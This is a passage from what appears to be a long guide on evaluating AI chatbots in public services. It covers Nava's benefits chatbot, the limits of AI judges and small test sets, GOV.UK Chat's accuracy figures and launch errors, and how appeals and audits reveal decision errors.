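The rise of four answers is also weak evidence of general improvement. Twenty coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 about half the time. LLMs can also give different answers to the same question, so the team should run the old version twice to see how many answers change.

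Nava, an American company that builds technology for public services, ran into this sort of trade-off with a chatbot that answers benefits caseworkers' questions and quotes the official sources it used. Nava's *Refining an AI chatbot that cites its sources* explains that the search tool could read only about 500 words at a time, while some policy manuals ran to over 1,000 pages. The team first cut the documents into fixed blocks of about 500 words. This gave the LLM enough context, but the quotations could start and end mid-topic, and they were too long for caseworkers to read with a client on the phone.

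The team then split the documents by paragraph. The quotations became readable, but the answers got worse because the LLM had less context and found it harder to pick the right passages. Evaluators who rated only the quotations would still have preferred this second version to the first. For the third version, the team gave the LLM longer sections that followed the documents' headings and showed caseworkers only the most relevant paragraphs. According to Nava, this gave good answers and readable quotations. Other teams can copy the method, but Nava reports no scores for the three versions, so they cannot tell how much accuracy the second version lost.

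### When the test set stops being a test

Each time a team fixes the failures it finds in a test set, the test set becomes a less reliable measure of how the system will handle new questions. The team may add an instruction that fixes one test question but doesn't help with any others. Even without such tailoring, the score can rise because the team keeps the version that happened to do best. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on the same 100 questions. If their errors were independent, the best score would average about 87%. Versions of one system share many errors, so the real inflation would usually be smaller, but not zero.

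In *Autorubric*, the average score on the 20% of prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers also used those prompts to choose which training checkpoint to keep. *Rubricon* reports results for every checkpoint tested, so its findings depend less on a lucky choice.

A public body can split its questions into a set that developers use every week and a set that someone outside the team holds back. The team runs the held-back set only before important decisions, such as a release. Once developers have seen which held-back questions the system fails and started fixing the failures, those questions belong in the weekly set, and specialists need to write new ones to replace them.

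Small projects often have too few test questions to hold some back. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (myndrws, 2025), written by the technical lead on a government department's internal chatbot, describes a test set of 60 questions, with reference answers and sources from the department's economists. The team used the set to judge changes to the chatbot's instructions and design. If the team had held back 20 questions, each would have counted for five percentage points of the score on those questions. Instead, the team watched colleagues use the tool, ran a month-long trial and carried out red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the system fail. These checks found faults that the 60 questions could hardly have revealed, such as links that did not open and different users unexpectedly sharing sessions.

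### Checking an AI judge against people

The loop requires someone to score the whole test set after every change, and few specialists have time to do that every week. An AI judge can do it cheaply, and myndrws puts the cost of a full run at about £2. But the team noticed that its automated scoring often marked good answers as failures, apparently because the chatbot's answers were much longer than the reference answers. One measure split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the reference answer. A long answer contains more claims that the reference answer leaves out, and a judge can easily mark these as errors even when they are true.

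If an AI judge marks answers down for being long, any instruction that shortens them will seem to improve accuracy. The team might then cut details that claimants need and see its score rise each time.

Before relying on an AI judge, a team should compare its marks with those of specialists who have scored a sample of the same answers without seeing them. The sample needs plenty of wrong answers, including serious ones, or it will mainly test whether the judge can pass good answers. Suppose specialists find 40 wrong answers in a sample of 200. The judge flags 30 of them, missing a quarter, and also flags 16 of the 160 correct answers. It still agrees with the specialists 87% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Its estimate of the system's accuracy, 77%, is close to the true figure of 80%, but only because the false alarms roughly offset the missed errors.

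Such a judge could still help a team choose between two versions, provided it makes the same kinds of mistake on both. It is not good enough to clear a release, because one of the ten errors it misses might be advice not to apply for support. Specialists still need to read the answers on high-risk topics and a random sample of the answers the judge passed. The team should decide in advance how many misses are acceptable and of what kind, as it would with a non-inferiority margin.

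The sample should also include answers that are nearly right. *OpenGovCorpus*, a set of 7,500 questions and answers built from the British government's website, includes several automatic ways to score a model. Those based on similarity to a reference answer failed to catch answers that did not suit the asker's circumstances. For example, an explanation of maternity pay for employees shares most of its words with one for the self-employed.

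When a test set is small, people can check every grade. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested Nava's chatbot on 89 questions about food assistance, first as multiple choice and then as open questions. GPT-4o matched each open answer to the closest multiple-choice option, or to none, and a researcher reviewed every match and corrected a few. The chatbot scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions but 76% on the open ones, often because it dwelt on minor points and never answered the question. Caseworkers ask open questions, so 76% is the better guide to how the chatbot would have performed at work. Both scores come from a system built on models such as GPT-4o, which are now well behind the best available.

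A judge that passed its check in January may be unreliable by June. The team should repeat the comparison whenever:

- the vendor updates the model behind the judge, or the team changes the judge's instructions or rubric;
- the system's answers change noticeably in length or style;
- the system starts to cover a new topic, language or group of users;
- the law changes.

Gosciak and colleagues note that recent federal legislation took food assistance away from many immigrants, including refugees and people granted asylum. A judge using reference answers from before the change would mark a chatbot wrong for stating the new rule correctly. Since some changes go unannounced, specialists should also score a small fresh sample regularly.

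### Nava's chatbot in Los Angeles

The caseworkers who used Nava's chatbot help people find and apply for benefits, often across a dozen or more programmes. The first version answered their questions directly from a nonprofit's policy database. Nava's team tried it on typical questions, such as whether an applicant should list a 20-year-old student who lives at home only in the summer. The team compared the answers with the programme rules and found that accuracy was "highly variable", according to Nava's *Experimenting with AI-powered tools in public benefits*. They decided to have the LLM summarise the policies it retrieved instead of answering directly.

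Nava held over 75 research sessions with caseworkers, specialists and families, according to its *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*. Caseworkers wanted to see the exact source text, so the chatbot puts quotations below its summary. The LLM only indicates which documents and paragraphs it used, and ordinary software copies the words, so the LLM cannot invent a quotation. The quotation can still come from the wrong source. In one example, the chatbot answered a question about the Earned Income Tax Credit but quoted a page about the Child Tax Credit. A caseworker who knows these are different programmes can spot the mistake at once.

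Each answer also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and a box for comments. Nava's staff reviewed the comments to find answers that needed correcting. When they read a comment such as "policy is out-of-date," they knew to start with the document.

In spring 2025, Nava tested the chatbot inside the Benefit Navigator, a website that caseworkers in Los Angeles County already used. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that the 14-week pilot gave 61 caseworkers at six organisations access to it. About 65% of them used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites that took part actively in training and encouraged staff to use the tool, and at sites that handled clients quickly rather than over many months.

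The satisfaction results were more mixed than they can sound. Nava asked caseworkers how likely they were to recommend the chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 10, and reported a median of 8, which it called high satisfaction. Chen, Esposito and colleagues reported a Net Promoter Score of 11, which they considered moderate. This score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Since 40% answered 9 or 10, about 29% must have answered 6 or below.

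Use of a chatbot can fall for reasons other than bad answers. In Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some caseworkers said that they checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool was there. Others already knew the answer or preferred official websites. Some feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. The chatbot also lacked local information, such as nearby shelters. Nava could add dates and local sources, but infrequent use may be appropriate for caseworkers who rarely need the tool.

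But the decline weakens the feedback. If about 40 people sent 14 prompts each, the pilot produced only around 560 prompts, spread over many programmes. People who gave up early did not rate later versions, so approval could rise just because dissatisfied users had left. Nava would not have learned about the missing shelters from ratings alone if caseworkers never thought to ask the chatbot for one. The team learned about such gaps by interviewing people, including those who seldom used the chatbot.

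In the pilot, Chen, Esposito and colleagues found promising signs that the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier, but they could not draw a firm conclusion because too few people took part and too few answered the final survey. Their estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% comes from a separate randomized experiment with hypothetical clients, discussed later, so it does not show that clients in the pilot got better advice.

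They also found that the chatbot wrote at a 10th- to 12th-grade level, above the recommended 8th grade. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, revised the instructions of another food-assistance chatbot after informal reviews by a state policy manager and the director of a nonprofit. Both wanted policies explained at a 5th-grade level without losing necessary details. Keeping the details is harder than lowering the reading level, since simplifying a rule often means dropping its exceptions. Only a full rerun of the test set would show whether any details were lost.

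### Answering for other people's choices

A public body that buys a model is responsible for behaviour shaped partly by raters it did not choose. It usually does not know who they were, what instructions they had or whether they understood benefits law. If the raters preferred reassuring answers, a chatbot may tell too many people that they will probably qualify for benefits. The public body can instruct the chatbot to mention why a claim might fail, but it cannot question the raters or reverse their choices.

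The agency is still responsible because it chose the model and decided to release the system, and a parliamentary committee or an auditor can ask it to justify both decisions. Even if the agency cannot explain why the model is overconfident, it can show that it looked for overconfidence, how often it found it, and what it did in response. If new instructions did not solve the problem, the agency could have sent those questions to staff, bought another model or cancelled the release.

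The contract with the vendor affects how much of this the agency can do. The contract can require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, keep the old version available while the agency reruns its tests, and reply to reported failures by a fixed date. The agency can also ask who rated the model's answers and against which criteria. A small council may lack the bargaining power to get all of this, but a vendor's refusal is worth recording because the record can show a later inquiry what the council knew when it signed.

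The Los Angeles pilot involved even more organisations. Companies including OpenAI and Google supplied the models, and Nava built the chatbot. Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Imagine LA ran the website and helped choose the sources, while caseworkers at six organisations decided what to tell their clients. A client who missed out on food assistance because of a wrong answer would probably have dealt only with the caseworker. To trace the error, an investigator would need the question, the answer, the passages the search found and the versions of the model and instructions in use that day. They would also need the log of corrections, to see whether anyone had already reported the fault and, if so, who decided not to fix it.

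## Testing with the public before release: the case of GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) developed and tested GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, for almost three years, from the first prototype in July 2023 to the official launch in May 2026. In *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reported an accuracy of 90%. Within weeks of the launch, tax specialists had published several wrong or misleading answers from the chatbot. The two findings are compatible, because an average accuracy of 90% doesn't show which answers make up the other 10% or how much harm they do.

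### The 2023 experiment

GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes an experiment in five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks and ending with a decision about what to do next. The first three took place inside government. Experts scored the answers together with the pages the search had found, and colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. About a dozen users tried the system in the fourth phase, and the team invited 1,000 to try it in the fifth.

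Users liked the chatbot more than the experts did. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found its responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The experts judged that its answers fell short of the accuracy a site like GOV.UK requires. A few answers contained invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Users may be less inclined to heed warnings on a government chatbot than the same warnings on a commercial one, which is a reason to hold the government chatbot to a higher standard.

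### Six criteria and three kinds of evaluation

The team kept the chatbot private and defined what it needed to improve. The Government Digital Service lists six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer keeps to the GOV.UK content that the search found.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
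- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

Each change had to improve at least one of these criteria without damaging the others. This is hard because improving one can make another worse. A chatbot that refuses every difficult question will score well on accuracy but badly on answer rate, and a longer answer is more complete but has more room for mistakes.

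The criteria also have two gaps. First, answers are checked against GOV.UK, so one that accurately repeats an incomplete page can pass. The chatbot does not use the technical manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, and for this reason *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, warns that it may not suit complex questions. Second, none of the six criteria, as the team describes them, grades an error by how much it could harm the person asking.

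Evaluation against these criteria took three forms. In automated evaluation, software ran test questions through the system after each change and compared the results with agreed answers, using AI judges for some of the scoring. The team's evaluation software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, tests one component at a time, so if accuracy drops, the team can check whether the search has started missing pages or the chatbot has started misclassifying real questions as small talk.

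In manual evaluation, subject-matter experts and content designers from GDS and other departments read conversations and scored the answers. The third form, live monitoring, uses software to track the system in use and flag possible problems for people to review. The software can flag only what its designers built it to recognise, so it may miss a false statement about capital gains tax that is fluent and polite. People therefore also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers.

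The manual work included red teaming, in which the Incubator for AI and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried to break the system. Members of the public tried as well. Over two pilots, the team counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every one. If those 508 were a random sample of future attacks, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% would succeed. But that assumption is doubtful, because attackers learn from failure and share what works. The count would also miss any successful attack that nobody noticed. And blocking jailbreaks doesn't protect people who ask honest questions from getting wrong answers.

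In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told Parliament that the government assessed the chatbot through "structured user testing and independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). "Independent" describes the security testing better than the accuracy scoring, because the accuracy assessors whom the Government Digital Service describes came from its own staff and other departments. They know the policies well, but they work for the government that wanted to release the chatbot.

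### What the team changed

The changes fell into five areas, several of which answer problems from the 2023 experiment.

| Area | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Favour authoritative, current pages, and split them at their headings | Some pages were too long for the LLM to handle |
| Retrieval | Rank passages by type of document as well as by similarity of meaning | A close match may be out of date or carry little authority |
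| Question handling | Have an LLM sort each request and choose how to respond | Ambiguous and inappropriate questions led to invented answers |
| Generation | Tell the LLM to use only GOV.UK guidance and cite it, and to give a partial answer if the guidance is incomplete | Answers contained unsupported claims and links to pages that do not exist |
| Guardrails | Block inappropriate questions, then check each answer before the user sees it | Earlier steps will sometimes fail |

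After the first pilot, the team noticed that some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. The team changed the question handling again, so the chatbot can now ask people to clarify.

The team also refused to make fixes for single questions because, with hundreds of thousands of pages to cover, it wanted each improvement to work everywhere. This guards against tailoring the system to its test set, but it is a problem when someone reports a dangerous wrong answer, because a general fix may take months. In the meantime, a public body can stop the error from recurring by sending the whole topic to a fixed page or a helpline, though this is cruder than improving the search.

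### The two pilots

GDS then tested the chatbot with the public, first on the web and later in the GOV.UK app. GDS gives these figures:

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 remote tests with timed tasks, 15 diaries, 4,764 user journeys | A study of answer speed with 144 people, observation of 12 |

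The reviewers scored answers to about one in 22 questions in the web pilot. In the app pilot, they scored half as many answers as there were questions, so this smaller pilot produced more evidence about accuracy. The timed tasks, diaries and observations showed the team how people used the answers, which scoring could not do.

Neither group represented the public. The web pilot, which GDS (2024) announced that November, sought people who use GOV.UK to run a business. The app pilot used Apple's system for distributing test software, which leaves out everyone with an Android phone and probably most people who find technology difficult. The app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot officially launched, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). A system can perform worse for these users than for the pilot testers, even if it hasn't changed, because they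 ask different questions and phrase them differently.

### What the 90% means

The accuracy score rose from 76%, the team's earliest benchmark, to 90% "across all topics". GDS credits both its data scientists and advances in the underlying models. The 2023 version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the latest uses Anthropic's Claude models. People outside the team can't tell how much of the 14-point rise came from evaluation and how much from better models.

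The team could find out how much of the 14-point gain came from the new model by running the old design with that model on the same questions. If that combination scored 86%, the model alone would account for ten of the 14 points. The answer would help public bodies decide where to spend money.

Assessors labelled an answer "accurate" only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed had dealt with only part of the question. So 90% accuracy does not mean that one answer in ten was false. Some of the failures were probably harmless, while others may have left out an essential condition. GDS has not published how many of each there were.

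Any score from a sample also has a margin of error. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of answers that are accurate and n is the number of answers scored. GDS does not say how many answers the 90% figure is based on. If it was the 1,338 from the app pilot, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/1,338), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure would be between roughly 88.4% and 91.6%. For a topic with 100 answers, the margin would be about 6 points.

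These margins somewhat understate the uncertainty. The formula treats every answer as separate evidence, but the app users asked roughly four questions each, and someone asking four questions about the same visa may get the same mistake four times. If this halved the effective sample size, the margin would grow from 1.6 points to 2.3. The formula also assumes that the assessors were always right. If they missed an exception that the chatbot also missed, scoring ten times as many answers would shrink the margin without correcting the error.

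An evaluation should also count unanswered questions. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gives, about 79 out of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none.

A user's risk of getting at least one inaccurate answer also grows over a conversation. At 90% accuracy, a person who receives four answers has about a 34% chance that at least one is inaccurate, if errors are independent. If errors cluster in hard topics, fewer people will get an inaccurate answer, but those who do may get several.

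GDS adds that the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants. The comparison is relevant because many people would otherwise ask one of those assistants. However, it does not show whether the chatbot is good enough, and the scoring standard favours a system that draws only on GOV.UK.

### How an average hides a weak topic

If 100 of the 1,338 answers were about capital gains tax and only 65 of those were accurate, the overall score would still be 90% as long as the other 1,238 answers were 92% accurate. Someone asking about capital gains tax on the sale of a flat would get an inaccurate answer about one time in three, and the overall score would not show this.

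There is some evidence that AI models have this problem with government questions. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested several general-purpose models and found them mostly accurate, but with a "long tail" of significantly wrong answers. It did not test GOV.UK Chat, whose design should prevent some of those errors.

The remedy is to score each topic separately, which requires far more answers. If the chatbot is right about 90% of the time on a topic, a team has to score about 385 answers to measure its accuracy to within 3 percentage points, so ten topics would take almost 4,000. A public body that cannot score that many should concentrate on topics where mistakes do the most harm, such as tax, benefits and immigration, and accept wider margins for the rest.

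Teams can also read too much into a low topic score. If a chatbot were exactly 90% accurate on each of 20 topics, and the team scored 100 answers per topic, the lowest topic score would typically be about 84% by chance. It makes sense to score a fresh batch of answers on that topic before deciding. If the score is low again, the weakness is probably real.

### Why satisfaction is a poor guide

In the app pilot's survey, 73% of respondents found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. Only 45 people responded, so the 73% represents 33 people and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The respondents were just 7% of the pilot's users, and people who gave up on the chatbot may have been less likely to reply.

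By the second pilot, the accuracy score had risen well above its earliest benchmark, but satisfaction had hardly changed since the 2023 survey. The two surveys were small and covered different groups of users, so they could have missed a real change in opinion. Still, anyone looking only at satisfaction would have seen little reason to keep the first version private and little sign that later versions were better.

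This is to be expected, because people ask a chatbot about tax when they do not know the answer. They can judge whether a reply is clear, quick and reassuring, but usually not whether it is right. Someone who is wrongly told that she owes no tax may be satisfied with the reply until HMRC asks her to pay.

GDS also found that satisfaction rose when it simulated replies faster than the actual average of 10.7 seconds. The newest models were more powerful but slower, and the team chose accuracy over speed, though a team with a satisfaction target might have chosen speed.

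### Launch, and what specialists found

GDS opened the chatbot to app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so that it could watch real use before many people arrived. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that by the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the team was seeing "the same level of performance" as in the pilot. At 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate, those questions could have produced as many as 1,300 inaccurate answers in seven weeks. Opening without publicity limits how many people an undiscovered fault can reach, provided that someone is reading the answers.

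In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), an outside group that works on tax problems facing people on low incomes, asked the chatbot some common tax questions. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot answered some of them well. It correctly told someone with £5,000 of bank interest that this was below the £10,000 at which savings income alone requires a tax return, and added that other factors might still require one.

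When asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, the chatbot wrongly said it would not. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the owner bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it away when it is worth £250,000, they have a gain of £100,000 to account for, even though they received no money.

The winter fuel answer is harder to score. A person with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to repay their heating payment, and the chatbot began with a confident "No". Repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so £3,000 of rent or interest would change the answer. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page. An assessor who reads every line might pass this answer, even though a hurried pensioner may stop reading after "No". A rubric should therefore include a rule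 on whether a condition can come after the conclusion it qualifies.

Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates and a former tax lawyer, asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 income would affect eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot said it would not, because the scheme "does not have an upper income limit", according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. In fact, the scheme has a well-known limit, and HMRC says each parent may earn "no more than £100,000" a year.

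The chatbot's conclusion may have been right on these figures, since £99,000 plus £1,000 is exactly £100,000. But the reason it gave is dangerous, because a parent who believes there is no limit could accept another £500 and lose the support altogether. The chatbot should also have asked for more information, because the calculation uses adjusted net income, which can differ from salary, as Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* points out.

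Published accounts differ on the chatbot's exact wording. In Public Sector Network's account, the chatbot said the scheme had no upper limit affecting someone at that level of income. That would be nearly true for a person on £100,000, although it would still leave out the limit. Assessors who saw the full exchange could decide whether the chatbot had said something false or left out a condition.

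*Government launches AI chatbot*, from the consumer organisation Which?, describes a subtler problem. When its writer asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot omitted the new digital reporting rules for landlords earning over £50,000. When she asked about those rules directly, it gave a detailed answer with dates and thresholds. The chatbot could find the information, but in this case only when the user already knew to ask for it. Test questions written by specialists can miss this kind of failure, because specialists tend to name the rule they are testing.

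### The government's reply and the limits of small samples

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for GDS, rejected Neidle's criticism, telling National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to the questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). LBC reports that Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, had said that the team had tested it "to essentially destruction" and that it was "much more accurate than the human context". To support the claim about accuracy, the government would need to put the same questions to the chatbot and to helpline staff and have specialists score both sets of replies blind. The staff would also have to be free to ask callers about their circumstances, as they would on a real call.

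The critics' tests also have limits. LITRG acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the government's and covered only tax, so its impression of lower accuracy does not refute the 90% figure. Specialists choose questions where they know there are exceptions, and journalists print the worst replies.

Even a random sample of this size would give only a rough estimate of overall accuracy. If 90% of answers were accurate, a tester who got answers to 20 random questions should expect about two to be inaccurate and would have an 88% chance of getting at least one. If five of the 20 were inaccurate, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy would still run from about 51% to 91%.

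However, a single example is enough to show that a fault exists. The chatbot's answer about the house was wrong, whatever its average score. It would be useful to ask it related questions next, about gifts of shares, gifts to a spouse and sales below market value. If most of those answers are right, the error was isolated, but if they are wrong in the same way, the team has found a weak topic that was not visible in the overall score.

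Users bear most of the consequences of the chatbot's errors. The consumer group Which? explains that taxpayers who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice in narrow circumstances, but the chatbot's repeated warnings, which help justify releasing an imperfect system, also make it harder for users to argue that relying on its answers was reasonable.

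Those warnings are still in place. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, calls the chatbot experimental and describes three introductory screens, including one that tells users AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. Neither this post nor the launch announcement gives a more recent accuracy figure than the earlier 90%. Data on how many users open the source links would also help, since the warnings protect only those who do.

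### What a release decision should record

GDS says the pilots made it "feel confident" about wider access. A record of the decision would let an outsider check whether what the team knew at the time justified that confidence.

| Entry | What it should contain | In GDS's published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The lowest acceptable score, set before the pilot, and a separate limit for serious errors | A score of 90%, with no stated minimum |
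| Worst topic | Its score, the number of answers behind it, and what the team decided to do | One score across all topics |
| Known failures | Unfixed errors, in enough detail for staff to recognise a repeat | A general statement that inaccurate answers are often incomplete |
| Who signed | A named person, the date, the evidence they saw and any objections | A senior responsible owner, identified by job title |

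The team has to specify in the threshold how it will treat the margin of error. A system that scored 90% on 1,338 answers would clearly pass a minimum of 88%, but would not clearly pass a minimum of 90%, because the true figure could be lower. The team also needs to set a tighter limit for serious errors.

If the worst topic falls below the threshold, the team can leave it out and release the rest. The government did this with translation. According to Which?, the chatbot doesn't offer translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. The government could have left questions about gifted property out of the first release for the same reason.

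With a list of known failures, helpline staff know what to expect, and an investigator can distinguish an error the team missed from one it decided to accept. The person who signs should have the authority to refuse. The chatbot's transparency record, GDS's *DSIT*, lists the Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner, but it describes the four-week app test of October 2025, not the public release.

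The signature should also cover only the version that the team tested. The UK government plans to change how GOV.UK Chat produces its answers by March 2027 and to show users the first part of a reply before the rest is ready. The second guardrail now checks the whole answer before anyone sees it, so GDS will have to redesign some of its safeguards. The 90% figure applies only to the tested version, so someone will need to sign again for the new one.

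## Reviewing live decisions and acting on complaints

The official who approves a release can consider only the errors found in testing. The rest turn up in live use, when a caseworker changes an output, a claimant appeals or an auditor reopens a file. Staff in different offices learn of these errors, and they often cannot change the system themselves.

| Source | What it can reveal | What often stays hidden | How it can lead to a correction |
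|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review | Errors visible in the file, before they do harm | Errors the reviewer does not recognise | The reviewer fixes the case and separately reports the fault |
| Override log | The outputs that reviewers change most | Wrong outputs that reviewers accept | A manager counts overrides by reason and sends patterns to the developers |
| Random audit | The overall error rate, including undisputed cases | Rare faults | Auditors report to the official responsible for the system |
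| User ratings | Confusing, slow or unhelpful answers | Convincing errors, and the views of people who gave up | The product team reads the comments along with the answers |
| Frontline reports | Recurring faults and their causes | Faults spread thinly across many offices | A manager has a duty to reply |
| Complaints | Delays, unclear letters and poor treatment | Errors that people do not notice or that benefit them | The complaints team marks cases that involve the system |
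| Appeals | Errors of law and fact, with independent reasons | The cases of people who never appeal | Lawyers send rulings to policy and technical staff |
| Incident reports | Serious failures, including those at other agencies | Failures that nobody publishes | A named official checks whether the agency's own system has the same fault |

An override log takes little extra work to keep because reviewers create it as they work through cases. Each entry should include the AI's output, the reviewer's version, the reason for the change and the system version. Without the reason, a manager cannot tell errors from matters of taste, such as a caseworker rewording a good letter.

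The log doesn't record errors that reviewers let through, so it can't show on its own what share of errors they caught. Suppose reviewers correct 200 of 10,000 outputs, and a later audit suggests that 500 of the final decisions are still wrong. If every correction was justified, reviewers caught 200 of 700 errors, or 29%.

Ratings can mislead even when the users are professionals. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. In a randomised trial on real past claims, officials rated the tool highly, and their work with it was substantially better than that in the historical files. But it was no better or faster than the work of officials in the same trial who had no AI. The tool may have made officials more consistent with one another. An agency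 that looked only at the ratings, or only compared the new work with the old, would have wrongly concluded that the tool improved the quality of the work.

Frontline staff can often explain how an error happened. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees American food assistance, describes one state that samples cases with error-prone details and asks frontline workers what went wrong. The fix may be as simple as a reminder email.

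Incident reports let an agency learn from failures elsewhere, though often late. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, includes Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, discussed below. One report in it, Michigan Radio's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek damages* (2022), appeared about seven years after the state stopped using the system to decide fraud cases automatically.

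### Why complaints mislead

Appeals can give a misleading estimate of how often a system is wrong. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If one in ten of the people wronged appeals, the agency sees 50 errors and misses 450. If another 150 people appeal against correct decisions and lose, 50 of the 200 appeals succeed. A manager who takes that 25% success rate for the error rate will overestimate it fivefold, while dividing the 50 successful appeals by all 10,000 decisions gives 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

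Trends in appeals are also unreliable. If the agency moves the appeal instructions to the back of its letter and half as many people appeal, it will find 25 errors instead of 50, even though it still makes 500.

The people who appeal also differ from those who don't. Someone the agency has overpaid has little reason to complain, and someone who has lost home care may be too ill to do so. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes food-assistance call centres in Missouri so congested that applicants could not complete a required interview, and nearly half of all denials were procedural as a result. People who cannot get through to finish an application will probably also struggle to get through to complain. The paper cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors.

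Appeals are also slow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that tribunal cases against Services Australia, the national benefits agency, took a median of 16 weeks to resolve. A faulty system could repeat the same error for almost four months before the first ruling.

A single appeal can expose an error that a large audit would miss. If an agency has misread the law, its auditors may apply the same misreading to every file, while a tribunal member starts from the statute.

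### Random audits

In a random audit, an agency picks past decisions at random and has someone decide them again from scratch. Every case has the same chance of selection, whether or not anyone complained, so the error rate in the sample estimates the rate in the whole caseload. In the example above, an audit of 300 decisions would find about 15 errors. The usual 95% margin of error would give a range of roughly 2.5% to 7.5%, or 250 to 750 wrong decisions. This range is wide, but the agency could not have worked it out from its 50 successful appeals. A random sample of 300 would give a similar margin for a million decisions, because the size of the caseload hardly affects it.

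Auditors need to look beyond the case file, because it seldom shows a job the applicant never mentioned or a housing cost the caseworker never asked about. When state auditors check payments in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food-assistance programme, they interview recipients again and collect new information about their circumstances.

Finding no errors in a sample does not mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

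highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n

The earlier 1% limit for 300 error-free cases comes from this rule, and it still allows for 100 wrong decisions in 10,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the agency would need 3,000 error-free cases. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they recognised only half and found none in 300 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%.

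### The cases nobody checks

Few agencies can recheck every decision. Code for America's *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* advises states to concentrate on the parts of a case that most often go wrong, then check whether the cases they reviewed contained errors. This check shows whether reviewers are spending their time well, but not how many errors remain in the cases they didn't review.

Suppose software flags 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and reviewers find 200 errors among them. If the other 9,000 decisions contain 300 errors, the software has missed most of the errors, though managers may be pleased that one flag in five led to a correction. Reviewing a random sample of 300 unflagged cases would turn up about ten errors and reveal the problem. Without such a sample, the agency may also train the next version only on cases that the old version flagged, and the new version will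 tend to flag the same kinds of cases.

If staff review only refusals, they may catch people whom the agency wrongly turned away, but they will miss a disabled person who received 10 hours of care instead of 20, because that case counts as an approval. SNAP's payment error rate, by contrast, covers only households that receive benefits, so a state can improve its score without helping anyone it wrongly refused. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect.

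### Using AI to choose food-assistance cases

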